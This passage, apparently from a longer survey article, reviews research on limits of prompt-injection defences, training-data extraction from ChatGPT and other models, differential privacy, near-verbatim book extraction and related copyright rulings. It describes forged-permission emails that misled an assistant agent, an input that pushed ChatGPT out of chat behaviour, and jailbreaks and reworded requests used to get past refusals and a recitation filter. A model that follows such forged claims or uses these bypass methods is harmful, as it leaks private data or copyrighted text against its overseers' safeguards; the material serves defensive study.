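Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no defence can be complete. They base their argument on a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, in which whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and under what conditions it may flow. An attacker can lie about any of these. For example, an email asking for a travel refund might say that the department head has approved it, and the agent should pay only if that is true.

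Suppose the agent receives exactly the same information in both cases, and let p be the probability that it pays. It makes an error with probability p when the approval is forged and with probability 1 − p when it is genuine. The two add up to

p + (1 − p) = 1

so at least one of them is ½ or more, whatever the agent does. Making the agent more cautious only moves errors from one case to the other.

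This result is weaker than the title of their paper suggests, because it applies only where two such cases exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this and add that better verification, such as a digital signature or a question to the user, can remove the ambiguity. They expect agents to face more claims they cannot verify as they become more autonomous, which is plausible but not part of the proof.

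Nor does the theorem make defence pointless where it does apply. Suppose that a share q of such emails are forged, that paying a forged claim costs H, and that blocking a genuine one costs L. The expected loss per email is

q × p × H + (1 − q) × (1 − p) × L

If one claim in 1,000 is forged, each forgery costs $5,000 and blocking a genuine claim costs $10 in staff time, then paying every claim costs an average of $5 per email, compared with $9.99 for blocking every claim. For claims of $50,000, paying every claim costs an average of $50, so blocking them for a person to check is cheaper.

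Their experiments show how easily such claims mislead current agents. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails to another, which was acting as an assistant with no permission to send anything. The attacker had the assistant's instructions and up to 45 tries per scenario. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for untuned emails. Its most common successful method was to forge an earlier message from the user. The best of these emails also worked 63% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 93% on Gemini 3 Pro. Two of Meta's filters, tested on the earlier pairs of emails, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling false claims of permission from harmless text, where guessing scores 0.5.

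CaMeL would at least stop the forged user message from adding an action, because the user's real request arrives separately and anything quoted in an email keeps the email's label. The theorem still applies, though, because a genuine approval and a forged one both arrive by email with the same label, so CaMeL must treat them alike unless it can check with someone. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that this kind of isolation makes an agent ignore real approvals. Many companies would probably accept that for large payments.

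### The defence trilemma

A second argument concerns "wrappers", programs that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove that a wrapper cannot simultaneously be continuous (similar prompts get similar rewrites), leave every safe prompt unchanged and make every result safe.

Let f(x) measure how dangerous the model's response to prompt x is, and call the prompt safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ. Imagine a path of gradually changing prompts that leads from a safe one to an unsafe one, and let z be the first point where f reaches τ. The wrapper D leaves every prompt just before z unchanged. Because D is continuous, its value at z must be the limit of those unchanged prompts, which is z itself:

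D(z) = z and f(z) = τ

So at least one prompt on the boundary gets through unaltered. This may be harmless, since a developer could set τ at a level where the response is still acceptable. A further theorem shows that a whole region of unsafe prompts remains unsafe after passing through the wrapper if the danger rises steeply enough beyond z. The condition is G > ℓ(K + 1), where G is the steepness, K limits how far apart the wrapper can move two nearby prompts, and ℓ is the most danger the wrapper can remove per unit of distance it moves a prompt.

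The proofs are computer-checked, but many real defences do not meet their assumptions. Text consists of separate tokens, so there is no smooth path between two prompts, and a filter that blocks some inputs is not continuous. Bhatt and colleagues prove a separate result for finite sets of prompts, but it shows only that a complete wrapper must turn some different prompts into the same one. A filter that replaces every dangerous prompt with a harmless message is designed to do this. In the group's own test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a wrapper that could make large jumps cut the number of unsafe cells on a grid of prompts from 66 to zero.

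Bhatt and colleagues list what their theorems do not cover, including changes to a model's training or architecture, output filters and human review. The theorems also do not cover CaMeL, because it restricts the agent's actions and may refuse them, whereas a wrapper only rewrites the input, so the trilemma is not evidence against CaMeL.

### When the user wants the agent to follow instructions

A more practical limit is that many jobs require an agent to act on what it reads. For example, a programmer may tell an agent to set up a project by following the instructions in its README file. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 41 defences and judged that 34 could not support such tasks. Most benchmarks leave these tasks out and use ones that the user's request fully specifies, so a defence can score well by cutting the agent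 off from outside text.

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of tasks that depend on outside text and tested eight defences on it, not including CaMeL. The best ones almost eliminated attacks that made the agent call the wrong tool. They did little against attacks that altered an account number or distorted a calculation, because the resulting action looked legitimate. Progent had reduced task completion only slightly on AgentDojo, but agents using it completed fewer than 30% of the tasks on this benchmark. Another defence, Task Shield, made the agent take three times as long.

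CaMeL can handle some of these jobs, since its program can fill in an address from a file or choose between branches the planner wrote in advance. It has no good way to carry out a request such as "do everything on my to-do list", because the list determines the steps. The privileged model would have to read the list, so anyone who could edit it could control the plan.

These are also the requests where an agent most needs protection. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had left open and ran the fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini with no defence. The attack succeeded 43% of the time when the request specified everything, 64% when the agent had to look up details such as the payee, and 88% when the user left the choice of action to the text.

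## Training data recovered from ChatGPT in 2023

In 2023, researchers spent $200 on requests to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training data, some with real people's contact details. Anyone who can send requests to a model may be able to recover text it stored during training. CaMeL doesn't prevent this, because it controls what an agent does with the data it reads while doing a task.

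### Why a model stores text word for word

A model can predict much of its training text from general patterns such as grammar. It cannot predict a stranger's phone number that way, so it can improve its prediction only by storing the digits in its parameters. Training on each additional copy of the text adjusts the parameters in the same direction.

A small increase in the probability of each correct token makes a model much more likely to reproduce a whole passage, because the token probabilities multiply. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, it reproduces a 50-token passage 0.5% of the time. At 0.99 per token, it does so about 60% of the time.

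*The Secret Sharer* (2018) describes an early test with planted text. The researchers chose eight words at random from a vocabulary of 267,735, which allows about 2¹⁴⁴ possible sequences, and inserted the sequence five times into 500 megabytes of Wikipedia articles. The best model they trained memorised the sequence well enough for an attacker to extract it. Other models of similar quality memorised it less, so a model did not need to memorise the sequence to predict text well.

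In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured what makes memorisation more likely. They tested the GPT-Neo models, which have between 125 million and 6 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. They gave each model the beginning of a passage from the Pile and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages reproduced by 19 percentage points. The share also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies of a passage in the data. The largest model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens and 65% when given 450, because a longer beginning brings out more of what the model has stored.

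Carlini and colleagues tested whether larger models were simply better at guessing by giving the same passages to GPT-2, which was trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

These percentages are high because the researchers chose many repeated passages. They estimated from a random sample that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of the Pile. Memorisation also varies between model families. A 66-billion-parameter model from Meta's OPT family reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo, perhaps because Meta had removed duplicates from OPT's training data or because that data only partly overlapped with the Pile.

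### How much a model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated a model's total storage by training small models on random tokens. Random data contain no patterns, so anything a model learns about them is memorisation. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 and therefore contained 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits of information. The researchers then calculated how many bits someone would still need to write down the data with the trained model's help:

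memorised bits = bits in the data − bits still needed with the model

This total rose as they enlarged the dataset, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

The models in this experiment had at most 20 million parameters. Other methods give lower estimates of bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2, based on made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for random labels.

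At 3.6 bits per parameter, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model could store about 29 billion bits. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it had room for only about 0.002 bits per token. A model like this cannot store most of its training data, so memorisation has to be concentrated in a small part of it.

When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text with all duplicates removed, the models completed fewer training passages as the dataset grew. Eventually they completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen. Text that appears only once in a huge dataset is therefore fairly safe from extraction on average, but this finding doesn't cover repeated text, such as an address that appears on a hundred web pages.

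### When a passage counts as extractable

The usual test is called discoverable extraction. A researcher who has the training data gives the model the beginning of a passage from it and compares the model's continuation with the original. The beginning and the continuation are commonly 50 tokens each, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026).

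In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) call a passage extractably memorised if an attacker without the training data can construct an input that makes the model produce it. Attackers usually lack that data, so this definition is closer to the real danger. Extractable memorisation is harder to measure, though, because the researcher has to find such inputs and then recognise training text in the output.

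A match between a model's output and its training data does not alone prove memorisation, because the model may have copied the passage from the user's request or continued a list of numbers it had never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) recommends running the same test on similar text from outside the training data, to see how often the model produces that text as well.

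The standard test also gives only a yes or no, based on a single try in which the model always takes the most probable token. Real products usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, and users can ask again. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n tries produce it at least once with probability p or more. The chance of extracting a passage grows with the number of tries.

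One example comes from Pythia, a family of open research models. The 12-billion-parameter version reproduced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token continuation correctly but ranked the correct 37th token second. The standard test always uses the top-ranked token, so the rest of the output was wrong and the passage counted as not extractable. With random sampling, however, the model produced the whole continuation with a probability of 16.2% per try. An attacker would therefore have a 51% chance of getting the passage within four tries and a 92% chance within 14.

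Hayes and colleagues found the same effect across 10,000 passages from the energy company Enron's emails in the Pile. On a smaller Pythia model, the standard test extracted 1.3% of the passages, while repeated sampling could extract up to 9.04%. But an attacker who wants to be 99.9% sure of getting a passage needs more than 169 tries to match the standard test's 1.3%. The standard test therefore understates how much a persistent attacker can extract, though it probably overstates how much an ordinary user would see.

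With so many tries, a model might produce some passages by luck. The researchers checked this with emails that were not in the training data. Only 0.3% of these had at least a 90% chance of being produced within 500,000 tries, compared with 4.4% of the training passages.

Exact matching also misses passages that a model has almost memorised. In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri classify about 90% of training sequences as partly memorised, which means that the model's top prediction is wrong for some tokens of the continuation. This figure probably overstates the danger, since a good model also predicts many tokens of unseen text correctly. But Chen and Shokri did recover some sequences that the standard test had missed because of one or two wrong tokens in ten.

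### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) describes an attack on OpenAI's GPT-2. The researchers gave the model short pieces of internet text and searched Google by hand for what it wrote in response. They confirmed about 600 memorised passages from a 40-gigabyte training set.

Nasr and colleagues suspected that the number was low mainly because checking was slow. They repeated the attack on open models with public training data and replaced the manual searches with a sorted index of the whole dataset. Without using the training data, the attack recovered 1,799 of 5,010 passages that the largest GPT-Neo model was known to have memorised. Earlier attacks had therefore produced far more training text than anyone had recognised.

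ChatGPT at first seemed to reproduce less of its training data than other models. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind it, to continue random pieces of web text. Only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to copied passages, compared with 0.85% for a closely related OpenAI model without chat training. A chat model replies to the user's text instead of continuing it, and is also trained to decline some requests.

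They then found an unusual input that made ChatGPT drop its chat style and revert to raw text prediction. Much of the output was nonsense, but some was copied from the training data, at about 150 times the rate of the earlier attempt. For $200, they collected more than 10,000 different passages. The longest had over 4,000 characters and came from a website's terms of service. Others included computer code, the abstract of a research paper, whole poems and paragraphs from novels. Copying on a larger scale later led to disputes over entire books.

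OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training data, so the researchers compared the model's output with a nine-terabyte reference set, which they built from four public collections of web text. They counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched exactly. They chose this length after checking newly written news articles against an older collection of web text and finding no shared run of more than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations.

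The method misses anything in ChatGPT's training data that was not in the reference set. When the researchers checked 494 outputs by hand with Google, they found 150 online, while checking against the reference set had found only 70. The figure of 10,000 is therefore an undercount. From the rate at which new passages kept appearing, Nasr and colleagues estimated that they could recover at least ten times as many with a bigger budget. They thought the total might come to a gigabyte of text, but this assumes that ChatGPT behaves like a much smaller open model.

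### Whose data came out

The researchers searched 15,000 of the outputs for names, phone numbers, addresses and other personal details, then looked these up in the reference set to exclude any the model had made up. They found memorised personal data in 16.9% of these outputs. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal data, 85.8% contained real data.

The 16.9% figure is a share of outputs produced under attack, so it does not describe ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. Nasr and colleagues put the number of people affected in the dozens. The attacker could not choose whose details ChatGPT would output.

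The confirmed details were already on the public web, where the researchers had checked them, so the attack itself probably did little harm to the people concerned. The same weakness would be much more serious in a model trained on medical records or a company's email, and the researchers warn against using language models for such purposes without extreme safeguards.

### Hidden text is still there

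Nasr and colleagues discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023 and reported it to OpenAI on 30 August. They gave the company the customary 90 days before publishing in November. Other people noticed the same odd behaviour in early August and posted about it online, but did not realise that they were looking at training data. The researchers thank OpenAI for helping to mitigate the problem, but do not explain what the company changed. The attack did not work on any other commercial model they tried.

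Blocking one kind of input does not remove memorised text from the model. The researchers had shown this with the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered from ChatGPT. When they gave it the beginning of each passage in a normal prompt, it completed only 3.5% of them exactly, while the related model without chat training completed 75%. Both models had stored the text, but chat training had made ChatGPT much less likely to produce it.

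The researchers' measurements showed that ChatGPT was the least private model in their study, although anyone who had tested only the chat model would have concluded that it had memorised almost nothing. Refusal training can likewise hide a behaviour from tests without removing it. A developer can get a more reliable result by testing the model before chat training, but outsiders could not do this for ChatGPT because OpenAI had not released that version.

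*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando et al., 2025), a later version of the study, describes two attacks that undo chat training. The researchers used them to recover thousands of training examples from commercial models, including ChatGPT. A company that blocks each attack as it becomes known is still vulnerable if someone finds another.

### Removing duplicates and filtering output

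Repetition increases memorisation, so one remedy is to remove repeated text before training. Carlini and colleagues compared models trained with and without this step. Removing it cut the share memorised from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages that had appeared fewer than 35 times in the original data, but did not help with passages repeated more than about 100 times. The researchers suspect the software missed copies with small differences, which are hard to find in hundreds of gigabytes of text.

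Results from Pythia are more discouraging. Its makers trained some versions on data with duplicates removed. Nasr and colleagues estimated that the attack could eventually extract about 5% less text from the smaller of these models than from its ordinary counterpart, and practically the same amount from the larger one as from its counterpart. They think the deduplication was too coarse and left too many repeats in the data. Morris and colleagues' results suggest that perfect deduplication would work much better, at least in small models. Even then, personal details would be hard to protect, because the same phone number can appear in many otherwise unrelated documents.

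A developer could also leave the model unchanged and block any output that matches its training data. This would stop long exact copies. A company that owns the data can build the necessary index, although the one for the nine-terabyte reference set took up 45 terabytes. Near copies are harder to stop. When ChatGPT was given the beginnings of passages it had memorised, it completed 4% of them with one to five wrong tokens out of 50, slightly more than it completed exactly. A filter that looked for shorter matches would also block ordinary phrases and legitimate quotations. A phone number is only a few tokens long, so a filter with a minimum match length would probably miss it.

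A provider can also slow extraction. Carlini and colleagues suggest limiting the length of requests, because a model reproduces more text when given a longer beginning of a passage. Hayes and colleagues suggest limiting the number of requests. A limit on number would have slowed the attack on ChatGPT, but a limit on length might not have affected it, because the attack did not depend on knowing how any passage began.

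### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any single piece of training data. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one piece, and let M be a training method that involves some randomness. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose ε is 2 and a model trained without a certain document would have a one-in-a-million chance of revealing a certain phone number. Adding the document can multiply that chance by at most e², to about 7.4 in a million, plus δ.

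*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes the usual way to achieve this. At each training step, software calculates how each example would change the parameters, caps the size of that change and adds random noise to the total, so that no single example can have much influence on the result.

The guarantee also covers anything done with the finished model without using the original data. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists among the basic properties of differential privacy that such later processing cannot weaken the protection. Giving the model an unusual input of the kind that worked on ChatGPT does not use the original data, so it could not get around the limit, whereas chat training offers no comparable guarantee.

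Google released VaultGemma in September 2025. It has 1 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3, but was then the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* still used it to study private pretraining in November 2026. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with δ at about one in ten billion. They tested about a million training passages and found no exact or approximate memorisation, while every earlier Gemma model had shown some.

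The protection is weakest for text that appears many times. The training data could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate sequence. For seven copies together, the factor of e² becomes e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which is so large that the guarantee offers practically no protection. The real leakage may be far smaller, but a random sample of passages is a poor test of this because it contains few heavily repeated ones. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially does not know a fact found in only one sequence but can generally learn one that appears in many. This helps it learn general knowledge, but it may also learn a person's address if the address is on many pages.

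### What privacy costs

The noise also makes it harder for the model to learn what its makers want it to know. To reduce its effect, Google averaged each update over about 518,000 sequences, which took 2,048 specialised chips. Even so, the resulting model is about as good as an ordinary model from five years earlier, by Google's own comparison. In the table, the first three rows are scores on standard tests, and the last two are the percentage of correct claims in encyclopedia articles the models wrote.

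| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion, no privacy | GPT-2, 1.5 billion, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Articles on scientific topics | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| Articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |

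The article results come from Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. The scientific articles were written after 2020, so GPT-2 could not have been trained on them. VaultGemma probably was, but it did no better than GPT-2. Gemma 3 is also a newer design, but Gemma 2, which was trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma, scored 50.3% on the scientific topics. Gemma 2 is twice as large as VaultGemma, so privacy may not account for the entire gap.

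Ramesh and colleagues found that when a private model fails to learn a fact, it tends to state something false rather than leave the fact out. They think this is because the noise spreads probability over more tokens, including wrong ones. In a small experiment with invented facts, GPT-2 with ordinary training learned a fact that appeared only once in each pass through the data. With ε at 13 or below, it did not learn even facts that appeared 60 times per pass. This threshold can't apply to all private training, since VaultGemma answers some trivia questions at ε = 2. Google's much larger batches probably explain the difference.

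Some of this sacrifice may go toward protection that a particular service does not need. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* points out that private training guards against an attacker who has the model's parameters, while most customers of a commercial model see only its output. The stronger protection makes sense for a model that anyone can download, or one whose parameters might be stolen.

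It is cheaper to take an ordinary model and use differential privacy only for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts it to a company's own data. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented a way to do this with the software Google had used for VaultGemma. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies the idea to a model that suggests code to programmers. This approach still reduces accuracy. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on new articles about AI, 37.7% of its claims were correct without differential privacy and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original model, which had never seen the articles, scored 32.9%.

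Private fine-tuning also leaves the pretraining data unprotected. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model private can create "a false sense of security", because it may already have memorised personal details from the web. A hospital that fine-tunes a model this way can protect its patients' records, but this would not protect the people whose contact details were recovered from ChatGPT.

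## Near-complete books recovered from commercial models in 2026

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover particular books whole, whereas the 2023 attack on ChatGPT had produced arbitrary training text. They extracted 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, almost word for word, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The result matters mainly for copyright law, because courts have begun to ask whether a model that can reproduce a work contains a copy of it.

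### An opening sentence and repeated requests

The researchers tested four commercial models in August and September 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. In the first stage, they checked whether extraction was feasible by giving the model the first words of a book, asking it to continue, and comparing its answer with the next words of the real text. They went on to the next stage only if one unbroken match covered at least 60% of those next words.

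In the second stage, they repeatedly asked the model to continue until it refused, it indicated that the book had ended, or they reached a set number of requests. They supplied no more of the book, so everything after the opening came from the model.

Gemini and Grok complied with the first request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a known jailbreak, which for *Harry Potter* took 258 attempts on Claude and 5,179 on GPT-4.1. Gemini needed no jailbreak in the first stage, as Ahmed and colleagues stress, but in the second, Google's interface at first cut the text off under a rule against reciting copyrighted material. The researchers adjusted their requests until it mostly stopped doing so. Only Grok produced most of the book without any safeguard intervening.

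### Measuring near-verbatim recall

A model rarely reproduces a whole book perfectly, so the researchers needed a measure that tolerates small slips but ignores chance resemblance. Their software finds runs of identical words that appear in the same order in the book and the output. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards anything shorter than 20 words. It then joins runs separated by up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100. What remains gives the near-verbatim recall:

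recall = matching words in the remaining passages / words in the book

Words in the gaps between matching pieces don't count toward the total. One 150-word passage of *Frankenstein*, for example, came out in six pieces and added 141 words.

The 100-word minimum is more than twice the 50 tokens, or about 38 words, that Nasr and colleagues required. As a further check, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, too late for any of the four models to have trained on it, and the novel failed the first stage.

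### Which books came out

The table shows recall for the books that passed the first stage on at least one model. The figures come from the paper's detailed results. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, these are up to 3.5 percentage points lower than the paper's headline figures of 95.8% for Claude, 76.8% for Gemini, 70.3% for Grok and 4.0% for GPT-4.1.

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
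|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5% | 9.4% | 14.8% | Second stage not run |
| *1984* | 95.5% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| *Frankenstein* | 94.3% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 92.3% | 74.0% | 69.0% | 3.9% |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
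| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 10.1% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 5.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| *Beloved* | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | Failed first stage |
| *Catch-22* | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | Failed first stage |

In 34 of the 45 completed runs, the researchers recovered 10% of the book or less. A thirteenth book, Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*, failed the first stage on every model. The method would probably recover less from other books, since the researchers mostly picked ones that an open model was already known to have memorised. But a low percentage of a long book can still be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok is about 3,700 words.

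Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these figures, because they tuned the settings separately for each model and usually report a single run. Recall can also be low for different reasons. On *The Hobbit*, Gemini wrote only 5,721 words before the run ended, but 86% of them matched the book. Grok wrote about 130,000 words, of which 5% matched. Gemini may well have memorised more of *The Hobbit* than the 5.2% it reproduced.

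GPT-4.1 always refused to continue during or just after the first chapter. The researchers recovered more when they restarted at each chapter by supplying its first sentence. They also extracted the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* through the ChatGPT web application, which they could not do reliably through the API.

### Costs and the companies' responses

The second stage for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* cost $119.97 on Claude, $8.16 on Grok, $2.44 on Gemini and $1.37 on GPT-4.1, which stopped after one chapter. Claude was expensive because each of its 480 requests carried all the text produced so far. If n requests produce T tokens in total, the model has to read roughly

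n × T / 2

tokens along the way. Claude wrote 117,843 tokens, so the formula gives 28 million, close to the 29 million that Anthropic's interface recorded.

The researchers notified all four companies on 9 September 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report, and the paper mentions no reply from xAI. By 29 November Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its own application, though nothing indicates that it did so because of the books. When the customary 90-day disclosure period ended on 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems.

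### The same pattern in open models

The choice of books came from *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), which tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books and found that memorisation varied greatly by book and by model. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was the extreme case. Lemley and Cooper, who both worked on that study, report in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) that a short snippet from the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book was enough to make the model generate all 304 pages. The output was a 99.2% match for the original, and many of the differences were American spellings in place of British ones.

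Throughout that book, Llama 3.1 70B gives the correct next 50 tokens a probability above 95%. A book of 100,000 tokens has 2,000 such stretches. If each had a probability of exactly 95%, random sampling would produce a perfect copy of the book about once in 10⁴⁵ tries (0.95²⁰⁰⁰). The researchers instead used software that searches for the most probable continuation, which reproduces nearly the whole book every time. People who download a model can use this software, but customers of a commercial service usually can't.

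Two older Meta models of similar size had memorised much less of the same book. Llama 3.1 70B also failed to reproduce Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which Meta is known to have used in training. It named the hero correctly but generated a different story. Extraction seems to work best on some very famous books, perhaps because copies and quotations of them are common on the web. But the four commercial models returned almost none of *The Da Vinci Code*, even though it was an enormous bestseller.

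### A disputed test with fine-tuning

Comparable tests of newer commercial models are hard to find. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of roughly the same age (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1) on an author's books. They then gave each model summaries of passages from a book left out of the fine-tuning and asked it to write the passages in the author's style. GPT-4o's output covered 4.9% of *Life of Pi* before fine-tuning and 32.5% afterwards. For some books, the reported coverage reached 85–90%.

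Those percentages are not comparable with the 95.8% from Claude. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, points out that the measure counts any five-word match anywhere in the book, pooled over 100 answers to each summary. The summaries also supply names and events, so a good writer could produce some of the same phrases without having memorised anything. A control with books too new to be in the training data would have shown how often this happens, but the original study did not include one. In 24 of the study's 243 results, coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no single answer matched more than 20 consecutive words of its passage.

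Cooper co-wrote the rival January study, but the criticism is based on the paper's own numbers and code. It doesn't refute the whole result, because the longest match was about 460 words, far too long for chance, and Cooper accepts that fine-tuning can bring out memorised text. The test shows that these models contain text from some books, but it doesn't reliably measure how much.

### Why it matters whether the model contains a copy

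A printout of 76,000 words from *Harry Potter* is plainly a copy, but it is much less clear whether the model contained a copy before anybody asked for one. Lemley and Cooper explain that if it did, making the model was itself an infringement unless a defence applies, even if nobody ever extracts the book. Every download of an open model would make another copy. A court could also order the model destroyed, as *The New York Times* has requested in its case against Microsoft and OpenAI. Removing only the book would be difficult, because nobody knows how to find and erase one text in a model's parameters.

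Two European courts ruled on the question within a week of each other in November 2025. In Munich, the music rights society GEMA had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's chatbot reproduced them largely word for word in response to simple queries. On 11 November the court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, and that this memorisation was itself a reproduction under copyright law.

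The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in the model and in its answers. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reports that each violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000, and that OpenAI must pay damages and disclose the revenue it earned from the reproductions. OpenAI appealed in early December, according to the law firm MME (2026). The case was still under appeal when Lemley and Cooper's article appeared in 2026, and it could reach the EU's Court of Justice.

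The English High Court had reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Getty Images sued its maker, Stability AI, but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Getty argued instead that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as software, could be an infringing copy, but found that the model's weights stored none of Getty's pictures. The judgment, as quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

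The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) notes that Getty never argued that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its pictures. It argued instead that making the weights would have been an infringement had Stability AI done so in Britain. GEMA, by contrast, could show the court that the chatbot reproduced its lyrics. The English judgment is therefore weak evidence of how a court would rule on a model that reproduces *1984*.

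Getty's appeal may not settle what the weights contain either. In December 2025 a judge allowed Getty to challenge the meaning of "infringing copy". Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty says something can be an infringing copy even if it never contained an actual copy. If Getty wins on that ground, the court need not decide the question. Taylor Wessing (2026) adds that only the downloadable version was imported, since the web version runs on servers abroad, so a company might escape liability by keeping its weights out of the country.

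### A test based on ease of extraction

American courts have not yet decided whether a model can be a copy. Under US law, a copy is a material object in which a work is "fixed" stably enough for people to perceive or reproduce it. The US Copyright Office considers anything contained in a model's weights to be fixed. Lemley and Cooper agree that weights can hold a copy, but only of works that are easy to extract.

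They contrast Llama 3.1 70B with Microsoft Word. Word contains every letter needed to write *Harry Potter*, but nobody would say it contains the book, because a user would have to type the whole text to retrieve it. With Llama 3.1 70B, a user types a short passage and gets the rest. They think a court would probably find that the model contains a copy.

A book that takes thousands of tries to extract is different. If one answer in 1,000 is a passage from the book, the other 999 are mostly new text, and it would be strange to say that all of them were already stored in the model. Lemley and Cooper think that, legally, this model probably holds the ingredients of the book but no copy. A rate of one in 1,000 is still overwhelming evidence of memorisation, because the researchers measured probabilities of at most 10⁻¹⁶ for text that a model could not have seen.

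Others object that extraction reveals little about what the weights contain. According to Lemley and Cooper, Haviv and colleagues compare it to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where separate software must interpret the signals before the picture appears. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no such separate system, because the model generates the text itself. This seems right for *Harry Potter*, since a short opening could hardly have supplied the other 300 pages.

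Under their test, a model could come to count as a copy because researchers found a better extraction method, even though its weights had not changed. This is because ease of extraction depends on the methods people know. They call this result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies, including Meta and Anthropic, in several of these cases, but had no clients when the article appeared.

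### American cases

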